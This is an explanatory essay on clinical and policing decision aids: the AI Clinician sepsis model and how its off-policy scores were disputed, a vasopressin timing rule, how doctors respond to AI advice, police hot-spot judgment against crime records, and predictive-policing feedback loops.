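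The AI Clinician divides each stay in intensive care into four-hour blocks and sorts each block into one of 750 states, which group patients with similar vital signs, laboratory results and other recorded facts. Five levels of fluid and five levels of vasopressor make 25 possible actions. The system counts how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each action. A policy assigns an action to every state. Its value is the average result expected for patients under it, with +100 for a patient who survives 90 days and −100 for one who dies.

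An invented example shows the calculation. In one state, doctors gave 50 patients fluids, after which 30 moved to a milder state and 20 to a worse one. They gave another 50 patients vasopressors, after which 40 moved to the milder state and 10 to the worse one. If 90 percent of patients survive from the milder state and 50 percent from the worse one, the expected survival is

fluids: 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74 percent

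vasopressors: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82 percent

The policy is therefore to give vasopressors in this state. Survival from the next two states also depends on the treatment given there, so the program repeats the calculation across all the states until changing an action no longer improves the result.

The answer is right only if the two groups of 50 were alike at the start. If doctors gave fluids to patients who looked worse in some way that the records don't show, vasopressors will look more effective than they are, because the patients who received them were healthier. Pneumonia models made asthma look protective in much the same way.

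On average, the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than doctors had given. Komorowski and colleagues reported that the system's policy had a reliably higher value than the doctors' policy. They also reported that, in a separate group of patients, mortality was lowest when the doses doctors gave matched those the system recommended.

### Scoring advice that doctors did not follow

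Nobody had treated patients with the AI Clinician, so its value had to come from records of other decisions. The researchers used importance sampling, which gives most weight to the patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends. For each patient, the weight is a product over all the decisions in the stay:

weight = product of (chance that the policy takes the recorded action ÷ chance that doctors take it)

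The policy's estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes.

In a simple example, 100 patients are in the same state and each needs only one treatment decision. Doctors gave 20 of them vasopressors, which the policy recommends for all 100. Each of the 20 gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5, so together they represent the whole group, and the other 80 get a weight of zero. If 16 of the 20 survived, the estimated survival rate under the policy is 80 percent. The estimate is sensible if the 20 treated patients resemble the other 80.

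When a stay involves many decisions, the estimate depends on the few patients whose treatment matched the policy at every one. If a stay has ten decisions and doctors agree with the policy half the time at each, only about one patient in 1,024 is treated that way throughout, and that patient counts 1,024 times. The estimate is least reliable where the system departs furthest from usual practice, which is also where a doctor would most want to know whether the system is right.

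### A policy of giving no drugs

Komorowski and colleagues had also scored a policy of giving no patient any fluids or vasopressors, and in most of their 500 runs it scored higher than the doctors. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed this odd result in the original study and reported it in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

Doing nothing for patients with sepsis cannot be better than treating them, so something was wrong with the score. Suppose 60 of 100 patients are mildly ill, get neither treatment, and 57 of them survive. The other 40 are very ill, all get treatment, and 24 survive. The doctors' survival rate is 81 percent. Importance sampling estimates a 95 percent survival rate for the policy of no treatment, because it counts only the 60 mildly ill patients, whose care matched that policy. The records contain no severely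 ill patients who went untreated, so the estimate leaves out the deaths the policy would cause.

Jeter and colleagues argued that the AI Clinician could benefit in the same way. When a very sick patient died despite good care, the death counted against the doctors, but the case had almost no weight in the system's score if the system would have recommended a different treatment. A policy could therefore score well by matching doctors' treatment in easy cases and departing from it in hard ones.

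They also built their own version from the records of 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. For one patient, it recommended no treatment during a long stretch of dangerously low blood pressure. They blamed this partly on the reward, which counted only survival, not blood pressure. Their version used one-hour blocks because they thought the AI Clinician's four-hour blocks were too long. Within four hours, a patient's pressure can plunge and then recover after a doctor starts a vasopressor. The block's summary may then show a normal pressure and a vasopressor, and a program could learn from this to give the drug to people who don't need it.

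Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, agreed that the score for giving no drugs covered only the healthiest patients. They denied that the AI Clinician had the same problem, since it recommended more vasopressor than doctors used and so could not have learned to leave patients untreated. They called the patient with low blood pressure a cherry-picked example from a different model. That patient's own doctors had also tolerated a very low pressure for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor. On the reward, they cited trials in which treatment improved short-term measurements but worsened survival.

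The reply answers the charge that the system had learned to do nothing. But it does not show that the score is reliable, because even if a policy recommends plenty of drugs, the evaluation can give little weight to the cases where its advice would have gone badly. Komorowski and colleagues themselves wrote that little can be inferred where the system and the doctors differ, whichever was right.

Komorowski and colleagues had tried to limit the danger by excluding actions that doctors almost never took. But in 237 of the 750 patient states, almost a third, at most 5 percent of doctors' decisions had matched the recommended action. The researchers said that the system was nowhere near ready for clinical use and needed testing on future patients.

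### Vasopressin for more patients, and sooner

For septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, doctors usually start with the vasopressor norepinephrine. If blood pressure remains low, they can add a second drug, vasopressin, but they differ on when. In a later, narrower project, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to find a rule for when to add vasopressin.

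The study covered 14,453 patients at 232 American hospitals. The researchers trained the model on 3,608 patients in California and tested the rule mainly on 10,217 patients from other hospitals. The rule made a yes-or-no decision every hour, and its reward included blood pressure and other short-term measures as well as survival. These choices addressed some of the complaints about the AI Clinician.

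The rule advised vasopressin for 87 percent of the patients at the other hospitals, whereas doctors gave it to 31 percent. It also advised starting sooner, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. Patients were less likely to die in the hospital when their doctors' decisions matched the rule, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.81 (95 percent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). The odds of death are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. If the ratio held for a whole hospital stay, a 40 percent risk of death would fall to about 35 percent.

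"Adjusted" means that the researchers weighted the patients so that those whose care matched the rule resembled the others on the recorded facts. The weighting cannot balance facts missing from the records, such as where the infection was and how soon doctors dealt with its source.

Such a gap could produce the whole result. Suppose vasopressin has no effect, and 30 percent of patients die if surgeons drain the infection early and 50 percent die if they drain it late. Early drainage was done for 65 of 100 patients whose care matched the rule, perhaps because their hospitals were generally faster, and for 35 of 100 patients whose care didn't. Then 37 patients die in the first group and 43 in the second, an odds ratio of 0.78. Kalimouttou and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer monitoring.

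### How well the result held up

Kalimouttou and colleagues ran several checks for hidden differences between the patients. One was the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the result away. For a common outcome such as death in septic shock, the usual method first converts the odds ratio to an approximate risk ratio by taking the square root of 0.81, which is 0.9, and turning it over to get 1.11. Then

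E = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) ≈ 1.46

A hidden factor would have to raise both the chance of care that matched the rule and the risk of death by about 46 percent. Early drainage in the invented example has a larger effect than that, and real differences between patients in septic shock can easily be that large. At the weaker end of the confidence interval, an odds ratio of 0.91, the required increase is only about 27 percent by the same formula.

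Another check looked for an association that should not exist, between following the rule and dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered block of time, and found no significant one. The check can expose some mistakes in the analysis, but it doesn't address the main worry, because sicker patients are no more likely to die in odd-numbered blocks than in even-numbered ones.

A more useful check was to replace the learned rule with a crude one that started vasopressin for everyone two hours after shock began. If the learned rule looked better only because attentive hospitals give the drug early, agreement with the crude rule should also have been associated with lower mortality, but it was not (odds ratio 1.10, 0.94 to 1.30). This is evidence for the learned rule, although the hospitals that happened to match each rule may have differed in other ways.

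The result was less stable when the researchers changed the analysis. In the Pennsylvania hospitals, accounting for differences between hospitals and intensive care units gave an odds ratio of 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01), an interval that just includes no effect. Giving later outcomes slightly less weight in training gave 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11). The association was no longer statistically significant with two-hour blocks or with equal weights for the parts of the reward. A large, reliable benefit should not vary so much with choices like these.

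Kalimouttou and colleagues called for randomized trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside. A trial would assign patients to early vasopressin at random, so both groups should have a similar mix of patients with early and late drainage, even if nobody records the drainage.

### What the guidelines and trials add

The rule is consistent with the guidelines on whether to use vasopressin. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign suggests adding it for patients who need increasing doses of norepinephrine, and rates the evidence as moderate, but sets no exact norepinephrine dose at which to start. ICU Management & Practice (2026) reports that 85.1 percent of the guideline panel add vasopressin in this situation, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.3. The disagreement is over how soon to start vasopressin and how many patients need it.

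A trial that began before OVISS appeared may help show when to start vasopressin. According to PRECIS-2's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial*, 13 American hospitals alternate each month between recommending that doctors add vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.1 and recommending that they wait until 0.4. The plan is to include 2,050 patients and compare deaths within 28 days. *NCT06217562*, the trial's entry on FDAAA TrialsTracker, a website that monitors trial reporting, lists a start date of February 2024, a completion date of July 2026, and a July 2027 deadline for results.

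Another trial, planned at the Cleveland Clinic, would compare early and late vasopressin in 300 patients. Veeva's *Early versus late adjunctive vasopressin in septic shock* describes an alert that prompts doctors in the early group to start the drug. Neither trial tests the learned rule. If earlier vasopressin saves lives in these trials, the rule's general direction will look right, but it will still be unclear whether a model is any better than a simple threshold.

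In VASSPR, doctors can ignore the month's recommendation. If many do, the two groups will receive similar care and a real benefit will be hard to detect. A trial of an advice system would have the same problem, so it matters how doctors respond to the advice.

### Ignoring, trusting and negotiating

For *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician with newer data and showed it to 24 intensive care clinicians, most of them senior doctors. Each clinician treated four patients from real records while thinking aloud. The researchers chose moments when the system's advice differed from what doctors had usually done.

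The clinicians chose the same treatment as the system 33 percent of the time without advice and about 42 percent of the time with it, a difference of roughly two decisions in 24. When a chart also explained the recommendation, they rated the system as more useful and felt more confident, but they did not agree with it more often. The comparison is rough, because everyone saw the versions in the same order, starting with no advice.

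In the recordings, seven clinicians ignored the advice in every case, and two accepted at least part of it every time. Three either accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. The largest group, twelve clinicians, negotiated, which might mean accepting the fluids but not the vasopressor, changing the dose, or delaying one of the two treatments. One doctor planned to start with fluids and add the recommended vasopressor within a couple of hours if the fluids did not work. Even in this group, the system had no influence on half of the decisions.

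Some clinicians had good reasons for refusing. One rejected a vasopressor and a small dose of fluid because the patient's high blood sugar was probably making her lose water. Eleven said they would want more information from the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs to see how the circulation responded. The system's doses also made it look foolish, such as an option of 75 milliliters of fluid over four hours, which a doctor compared to "sprinkling water on her."

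Other refusals came from habit or training. Eight clinicians expected the system to repeat the guidelines, and one objected that "we never jump straight to vasopressors." The evidence for giving fluids before vasopressors is weak, and the 2026 guidelines allow doctors to start both at once in some unstable patients. The study had no independent judgment of the best treatment, so nobody could tell which refusals were right. Several participants wanted published evidence that the system improved outcomes before trusting it, and some asked for a randomized trial.

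### One recommendation or several options

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment that added the missing judgment of quality. The experiment used a different model, which finds 100 similar patients in old records, groups them by the treatment they received, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. With twelve possible treatments, some of these rates may be based on only a few patients.

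The method can also make a treatment look good when it is only a sign of recovery. An example screen in the paper shows a recommendation to stop fluids and gradually withdraw all vasopressors, with a "low risk of mortality." Doctors tend to withdraw treatment from patients who are getting better, and such patients would have a low death rate anyway.

The researchers first scored the model by importance sampling on 6,928 patients. Overall, its policy did better than the doctors had. The advantage disappeared for complex patients, the ones doctors most want help with. In two such groups, patients with many abnormal measurements and patients with very different plausible treatments, the model's estimated value was below the doctors', though not significantly. The drop compared with other patients was significant.

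The experiment used six such cases. Five specialists, who did not see the model's advice, rated every possible treatment on a seven-point scale, and a decision counted as optimal if it had the top rating for that case. The 228 physicians, nearly all with at least five years in intensive care, each judged between four and six cases. Each physician made one decision without advice. For the rest, each was randomly assigned to see a single recommendation, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid.

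| What the physician saw | Optimal decisions | Expected if physicians always followed the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No advice | 47.1% | |
| Single recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The observed rates differed significantly only between the single recommendation and the options to avoid (adjusted odds ratio 2.08, p = 0.002). In the preregistered analysis, which used the full seven-point ratings, the same difference was only narrowly significant (p = 0.049). None of the displays was significantly better or worse than no advice, though the single recommendation came closest to a significant improvement (p = 0.077).

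The large gap between 56.3 and 31.8 percent shows that physicians did much better than they would have by following poor advice. It does not measure a benefit to patients. The fairer comparison is with the 47.1 percent they achieved alone, and that gain of about nine points could be due to chance.

The researchers had expected the less direct displays to protect physicians from bad advice, but these did not. When the options to consider were poor, physicians chose one of them 17.8 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent without advice. When the options to avoid included a good treatment, the share choosing it fell from 15.5 to 4.1 percent. One participant found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence," and 23 people who saw the options to avoid would have preferred to be told what to do.

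### Adapting poor advice

The physicians who saw a single recommendation chose the recommended plan 26.8 percent of the time, up from 8.0 percent without advice. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations, so some physicians followed poor advice.

Many others chose a neighboring plan. The researchers arranged the treatments on a grid, with fluids on one axis and vasopressors on the other, and called a plan adjacent if it was one step from the recommendation. In Henderson, the slow infusion that Manila Bulletin reported would have been this kind of adaptation. When the advice was poor, the share of adjacent plans rose from 25.5 to 38.8 percent, although the increase alone was not significant (p = 0.09). When the advice was good, the share fell from 48.7 to 21.3 percent as physicians moved to the recommendation itself. The difference between the two shifts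 was highly significant.

Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a surprising recommendation made physicians reconsider the case and improve on the advice. Some participants described this, and one felt as if somebody were watching and judging the decision. But only seven wrote that the system had made them think harder about the case, and five of those seven had seen the single recommendation.

A simpler habit could produce the same pattern without physicians knowing which advice is good. If they tend to move one step from their own plan toward the advice, those who start one step from a good recommendation will adopt it, while those who start further from a poor one will move closer without reaching it.

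When the advice was poor, adjacent plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away. This result depends on where the best treatments happened to lie in a few cases, and the researchers added the analysis after collecting the data. With other patients, a compromise could be worse than either the physician's plan or the system's. For example, giving half the recommended fluid would not help a patient who should have none.

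The finding shows another problem with measuring uptake. A hospital that records only whether doctors accepted or overrode the advice would count every adapted plan as an override, even if the advice had changed the treatment.

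## Police officers' lists of the worst streets compared with crime records

Researchers in several countries have asked police officers to pick out the places with the most crime in their area, then compared the answers with police records. The officers' answers often matched the records poorly. But the records leave out crimes that nobody reports, and they partly reflect where the police chose to look.

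### Ten streets from memory

Crime clusters in a few places, which the police call hot spots. In Cambridgeshire, in eastern England, 5 percent of the streets with any recorded crime had 51 percent of it over three years. A police commander there tested whether officers could name the worst streets, starting with 25 officers in a rural area. They had to list the ten streets with the most crime without conferring or looking at a map or computer. On average, they got two right. The commander then redirected some local patrols to the streets with the most recorded crime.

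The main study covered 123 people, mostly patrol officers, in five other areas. On average, they named 23 percent of the ten streets with the most crime, and nobody named more than six. They named 26 percent of the ten streets with the most harm, measured by adding up the recommended prison sentence for each crime. When the commander asked 40 of the officers about suspects, they named 9 percent of the ten people suspected of the most crimes and 5 percent of the ten suspected of the most harm. Six detectives who pooled their knowledge named one of the ten most harmful suspects and none of the most prolific.

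Officers' accuracy had little correlation with their years of service (0.05) or their time in the area (−0.10), where 0 means no relationship. Their confidence, which they rated from 0 to 100 percent, had no significant relationship with their accuracy. Kahneman and Klein would have expected both results, since officers rarely get feedback on the whole pattern. City officers scored higher than those in small towns and villages, at 27 percent compared with 17 percent.

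The scoring was harsh, though, because a near miss counted as a complete miss. Naming two or three of the ten worst streets in a whole police area is far better than guessing. Many officers in Peterborough named Crabtree, a group of cul-de-sacs that ranked 44th for crime, and they were right that it had a lot of crime, with 186 recorded crimes in three years. The total crime on an officer's ten streets would be a more useful measure for planning patrols. If the true top ten had 1,000 crimes and an officer's ten had 800, the officer could score two out of ten and still send patrols to streets with four-fifths as much crime.

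### An error rate of 97 percent that beat chance

Results from Northern Ireland look even worse for the officers. Macbeth's (2015) thesis, *Evidence-Based vs. Experience-Based Targeting of Crime and Harm Hotspots in Northern Ireland*, used areas that officers had drawn on a digital map in 2014 when requesting extra patrols. Macbeth divided the region into 19,217 street segments, most of which ran from one junction to the next, and called a segment hot if its crime count was well above the average for segments that had any crime.

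| | Hot | Not hot | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Inside an officer's area** | 99 | 3,971 | 4,070 |
| **Outside** | 164 | 14,983 | 15,147 |

More than 97 percent of the street segments the officers marked were not hot spots in the crime records, and the officers missed 62 percent of the segments that were. In a journal article on the same comparison, Macbeth and Ariel call the officers' areas "nearly always misplaced."

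That conclusion is too strong. There were only 263 hot segments, so even a map of 4,070 segments that included every hot one would have had an error rate of 93.5 percent. The officers' areas were large, and one covered most of the town of Strabane. A better test is whether they contained more hot segments than areas of the same size placed at random. The officers marked 21 percent of all segments, so random areas would have contained about 56 of the hot ones. The officers' areas contained 99. The odds of being inside an officer's area were 2.28 times as high for a hot segment as for any other, which means that the officers did better than chance. Macbeth misreads this ratio as meaning that they picked wrong streets more than twice as often as right ones.

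The officers still did not identify the high-crime segments very well. In Londonderry, which had more than half of the region's recorded crime, the odds ratio was 0.78 (95 percent confidence interval 0.51 to 1.21), so the officers there did no better than chance. This may be partly because officers were not trying to mark the segments with the most crime over a year. Their areas usually lasted about four weeks, and 35 of the 79 were for general concerns, including road accidents, drugs and the security situation.

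The comparison also favored the records, which could not be wrong because the thesis used crimes from 2014 to decide which segments were hot in 2014. A fair test would have used the 2013 records to predict the crimes of 2014. The records would probably have done well for crime as a whole, because the counts for the two years had a correlation of 0.84. But the correlation was about zero for home burglary, which was the officers' reason for drawing 12 of the areas. Burglaries are so rare on any one segment that one year's count is little help in predicting the next year's.

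### Crimes that officers see for themselves

Officers in Nottinghamshire had done better in an earlier study. Ratcliffe and McCullagh, in *Chasing Ghosts?*, asked 65 of them to mark hot spots on maps of their own areas. For home burglary, between 62 and 91 percent of the marks fell inside hot spots that a computer had found in the crime records, although those hot spots covered only 12 to 18 percent of the land. For vehicle crime, 41 to 60 percent of the marks fell inside the computer's hot spots.

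The officers explained the difference in group discussions. They had visited burglary victims and remembered how upset people were. Victims of vehicle crime mostly reported it to a telephone desk, and patrol officers seldom went to the scene. The officers thought vehicle crime happened "all over the place," but the maps showed clear clusters. Specialist teams had begun to take over the burglary visits, so officers expected to know less about burglary.

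Later studies fit this explanation fairly well. Mclaughlin, Johnson and colleagues (2007), in *Police Perceptions of the Long- and Short-Term Spatial Distribution of Residential Burglary*, found that 38 British officers were fairly accurate about where burglaries had happened over the past year, but less accurate about the past two weeks. *An Assessment of Police Officers' Perception of Hotspots* (2019) asked 54 officers in Belgrade about home burglary and judged that they perceived the risk well in 47 of 76 small areas, underestimated it in 25 and exaggerated it in four. No officer had marked any spot in 13 areas that had 49 burglaries in total.

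Officers therefore seem to know roughly where the crimes they attend happen. They are much worse at ranking individual streets or suspects, following recent changes, and locating crimes that other staff handle. An officer's view should count for less when it contradicts a system's finding about car theft than when it contradicts one about where a year's burglaries happened.

### Reported and discovered crime

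All these studies treated police records as the truth. A crime usually gets into the records because a victim or witness reports it or an officer comes across it. Recorded crime is therefore a proxy for actual crime, and reported and discovered crimes are imperfect proxies for different reasons.

Reported crime depends on people's willingness to call the police, so a street whose residents have stopped calling can look safe in the records. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, cites a survey in which American crime victims had reported only 40 percent of nonlethal violent incidents and 32 percent of property crimes. Reporting rates also differ between places and can change suddenly. After police officers in Milwaukee beat a man named Frank Jude, residents of minority neighborhoods made an estimated 22,200 fewer emergency calls than they otherwise would have. Macbeth warns that some people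 in Northern Ireland may not report crimes because they do not accept the authority of the police.

Crime may also go unreported because nobody is around to call the police. Researchers asked 35 police officers, ex-offenders and residents about crime in a neighborhood they knew well. All three groups named a corner store that did not stand out in records of calls to the police. The store had few occupied homes nearby. An officer who listed it among the worst places would have failed a test like the one in Cambridgeshire, even though the officer may have been right.

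The crimes police discover themselves depend on where officers go and what they look for. New York police made 1,851 arrests for possessing marijuana in public in 1994 and, after changing strategy, 39,212 in 2003. Arrests also shifted from the transit system toward public housing. Public marijuana use is unlikely to have grown 21-fold in nine years, so a model trained on those arrests would mostly have reflected the police strategy.

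### A simulation in Oakland

A forecast based on discovered crime can also affect its own future data. HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, summarizes a simulation of this by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. They took the algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police forces, and ran it on records of drug crime in Oakland, California. The algorithm divides a city into squares 150 meters wide and estimates the rate of crime in each:

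rate at time t = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's long-term rate, and the sum adds a temporary increase for each past crime in the square, where tᵢ is the time of that crime. In the model, each crime sets off an average of θ more, and ω controls how fast the effect fades. The only inputs are recorded crimes, so the algorithm cannot distinguish a square with little crime from one with few patrols.

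Lum and Isaac also estimated where drug users lived, using a national health survey and census data. Their estimates were spread across the city, while the police records clustered in a few poorer, mostly nonwhite neighborhoods. The algorithm targeted the areas where the records clustered, and by Isaac's account it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. Lum and Isaac then assumed that the extra patrols would find 20 percent more crime in the targeted squares. With those discoveries added to the data, the algorithm predicted increasingly high odds of crime in the same squares.

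PredPol objected that it did not forecast drug crime, and critics noted that people do not always use drugs at home. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* replies that drug crime was useful because health surveys offer a separate estimate of it, and that the feedback loop does not depend on those estimates. Both replies seem right. But Lum and Isaac assumed the 20 percent figure, and The Markup (2021), a news outlet, notes that the study did not involve actual predictions. The study shows how a feedback loop could arise but does not measure how strong one has been in any city.

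### Two districts with the same crime

In an invented example of the loop, districts A and B have equal amounts of crime, but the police have patrolled A more and recorded 60 crimes there and 40 in B. The force has 100 patrols a year, and a patrol finds a crime half the time in either district. All new records come from patrols.

| Patrol plan | New crimes found in A | New crimes found in B | A's share of all records |
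| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 patrols to A and 40 to B, for one year | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| All patrols to A, for one year | 50 | 0 | 73% |
| All patrols to A, for ten years | 500 | 0 | 93% |

If the force splits its patrols in proportion to the records, the original error persists. The forecast also looks accurate, because it predicts that 60 percent of next year's recorded crime will be in A, and the police then record 60 percent there. If the force sends every patrol to the top district, the records become more lopsided each year. An officer who said that B was just as bad would be right, but would look more mistaken each year.

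Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used a model that includes chance to study patrols sent in proportion to recorded crime. In the model, an urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in area A and a black ball for each one in area B. Each day someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, and its color decides where the only officer goes. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that color goes into the urn.

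When the districts have equal crime, A's share of the balls eventually settles at a level that depends on the starting numbers and on luck in the early draws, and is not necessarily half. With 60 red and 40 black balls, A's share usually ends up between 50 and 70 percent. With only six and four, luck matters much more, and B ends up with the larger share about a quarter of the time. In either case, more data will not bring the shares back to equal.

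Small real differences can grow too. Ensign and colleagues prove that if a patrol finds a crime 10 percent of the time in one district and 11 percent in the other, the model eventually sends every patrol to the second district. But if each district starts with 100 records, the second one's share typically won't reach 90 percent until the police have recorded more than three trillion crimes. The shift is faster when the difference is larger and old records drop out. In a version with Oakland's estimated drug-use rates, the busier of two areas should have received 57 percent of patrols but was receiving nearly all of them within 1,000 simulated days.

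### Correcting for patrols

The remedy is to account for how much the police patrolled each district. In the invented example, 60 patrols found 30 crimes in A and 40 patrols found 20 in B, so both districts had the same rate of half a crime per patrol.

Ensign and colleagues get the same result by filtering the records before they reach the software. The larger a district's share of patrols, the larger the share of its discovered crimes the filter discards at random. District A gets 60 percent of the patrols, so the filter drops 60 percent of its 30 new records and keeps 12. District B gets 40 percent, so the filter drops 40 percent of its 20 and keeps 12. Repeating this every year moves the records toward an even split. A police force could do this without access to the inner workings of the software it buys. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, the corrected forecasts fluctuated around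 the true rates, though they remained noisy.

The correction must not adjust the count of reported crimes, because a resident can report a burglary whether or not a patrol is nearby. The force needs to record how it learned of each crime and where its patrols went. It also needs some patrols in every district, since no formula can estimate what patrols would have found in a place they never visited. The correction assumes that a patrol is equally likely to notice and record a given crime anywhere. If officers in A search twice as many people per patrol, A will still look worse than B after the correction.

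### How much victims' reports help

Defenders of crime forecasting reply that most systems use crimes that victims report, such as burglary and car theft, rather than arrests. This answers the strongest version of the feedback argument well. When Ensign and colleagues gave reported and discovered crimes equal weight, the feedback loop became much weaker. For the same two areas of Oakland, their formula gives the busier one about 60 percent of patrols instead of the correct 57, an error that would hardly matter to a police commander.

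That result assumes that people report the same share of crimes everywhere, which they do not. Patrols can also affect reporting. Isaac cites a study of 26 large American cities in which a 10 percent increase in officers per resident went with a rise of about 1.5 percent in the reporting of household thefts. An effect of that size would produce only a weak feedback loop. The larger problem with reported crime is probably that people in some neighborhoods consistently call the police less than people in others, which correcting for patrols does not fix.

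### The Los Angeles trials

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested PredPol's algorithm on reported crimes with police forces. They compared it with crime analysts, who spent hours each day studying maps and intelligence, so the trials provide little evidence about patrol officers' own judgment. The algorithm and an analyst each chose 20 squares per shift as likely places for crime. In three divisions of the Los Angeles police, each day was randomly assigned to either the algorithm's squares or the analyst's, and the officers did not know that there were two kinds.

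Mohler and colleagues counted crimes in squares that officers had not been given, so that patrols would not affect the measure of accuracy. In the Southwest Division, the algorithm's squares contained 4.7 percent of crimes and the analyst's 2.1 percent, while random squares would have contained about 1 percent. In two areas of Kent, in England, the algorithm's squares contained 9.8 and 6.8 percent, compared with 6.8 and 4.0 percent for the analyst. All the analysts did about as well as a simple count of the past week's crimes. The algorithm did better than that count, so the older records helped it predict crime.

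A forecast can be twice as good as an expert's and still be wrong nearly every time an officer checks it. Over 117 days in Southwest, the algorithm chose up to 4,680 squares, and 46 crimes happened in them. At that rate, about 99 squares in 100 have no crime of the predicted kinds during the shift. Telling the officer that the software predicts a burglary in a square would be misleading, because the forecast means only that the risk there is several times the average.

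The evidence that the forecasts reduced crime is weaker. With an average amount of patrol time, the algorithm's squares were associated with 7.4 percent less crime and the analysts' with 3.5 percent less, but only the algorithm's reduction was statistically significant. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), two of whom had worked on the original trials, say in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that the estimates are too imprecise to show that the algorithm prevented more crime than the analysts did.

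Brantingham and colleagues also found that the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analysts' days. On the algorithm's days, total arrests in each division were about the same or slightly lower, while arrests and crime inside the chosen squares both roughly doubled. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower with the algorithm in the third, at 8.5 percent compared with 14.9 percent on the analysts' days.

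This is good evidence that switching from analysts to the algorithm did not make arrests more unequal in the short run, but, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that the arrests were fair. The analysts also worked from police records, so the comparison would not reveal any bias common to both methods. The doubled arrests did not distort later forecasts because the algorithm used reported burglaries and thefts. If a force had trained it on arrests, those made on each day's patrols would have raised the forecasts for the same squares and sent officers back there.

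### What the records can support

When crime records contradict an officer, the system should report what the records show in terms the officer can check. It can fairly challenge the officer's memory with "Residents reported 31 burglaries on this street last year and 12 on the one you named." It should not say "This street is more dangerous," because people on the other street may have stopped calling the police. For drug offenses and other crimes that officers mostly discover themselves, the screen should show discoveries per hour of patrol. If a street has had hardly any patrols, the system should not rank it.

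An officer who lists a street that the records miss should only have to give a reason why they would miss it, such as an isolated store or residents who are afraid to call. The force can then go and look. Ensign and colleagues point out that, in their model, a force that chose patrol locations at random would learn the true crime rates, because old records would no longer decide where officers go. Random patrols are too wasteful to be the main strategy, but a force could set aside a few each week and include the streets that officers and the system disagree about. For crimes that patrols rarely see, such as burglary, it would do better to ask a sample of residents on both streets what crimes they had experienced, including any they had not reported.

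## When police officers follow a forecast and when they do not

A crime forecast makes a difference only if officers act on it. In a Dutch experiment, officers trusted a system's advice less when it contradicted their professional judgment. In Spain, officers reportedly leave a computer's rating of the danger to a domestic violence victim unchanged about 95 percent of the time. The Dutch result measures trust and the Spanish one measures how often officers change the rating, so the two don't necessarily conflict. The Spanish rules also keep some disagreement from showing up in the 95 percent figure.

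### Two places to wait for a robber

In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested a mock system on 124 Dutch police officers. Each officer read up to three short scenarios (a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing) and had to help close off the area. The system predicted how the offenders would flee and recommended one of two places to wait. The officer then chose one of the two places.

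The researchers interviewed other officers beforehand to learn which place would fit police judgment. Those officers said that people who rob cash machines almost always escape by fast car on a highway, so the place near the highway fit and the other did not. The researchers randomly assigned which place the system recommended and whether it gave a one-sentence explanation. The explanation for the place away from the highway was that choosing it would prevent the suspects from fleeing into the neighboring town.

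Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 (none at all) to 7 (complete). Across 294 completed scenarios, the averages were as follows.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Advice fitted police judgment** | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| **Advice went against it** | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers rated advice 0.38 of a point lower when it contradicted their judgment (95 percent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62), a drop of about a third of a standard deviation. They still rated that advice well above 4, the middle of the scale, so Selten and colleagues go too far when they write that officers "only trust" advice that confirms what they already thought.

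The effect on officers' choices may have been small. Each extra point of trust multiplied the odds of following the advice by about 1.28, so a difference of 0.38 points would multiply them by about 1.10. If 50 percent of officers followed the less trusted advice, about 52 percent would follow the more trusted advice. This estimate includes only the part of the effect reflected in the trust ratings. The researchers did not directly compare how often officers followed each kind of advice. They also excluded from the analysis a group that received no advice, whose choices would have shown how many officers would have gone to each place anyway.

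Some loss of trust is reasonable, although Selten and colleagues describe the pattern as confirmation bias. Suppose that robbers take the highway in 80 of 100 cases, as an experienced officer believes, and that the system is right 75 percent of the time whichever way they go. It will recommend the highway 65 times and be right 60 times (92 percent). It will recommend the other place 35 times and be right 15 times (43 percent). An officer who knows how robbers behave should therefore trust the system less when it contradicts that knowledge. We can't tell from the experiment whether the officers' trust fell too much or too little, because nobody had established which place was right.

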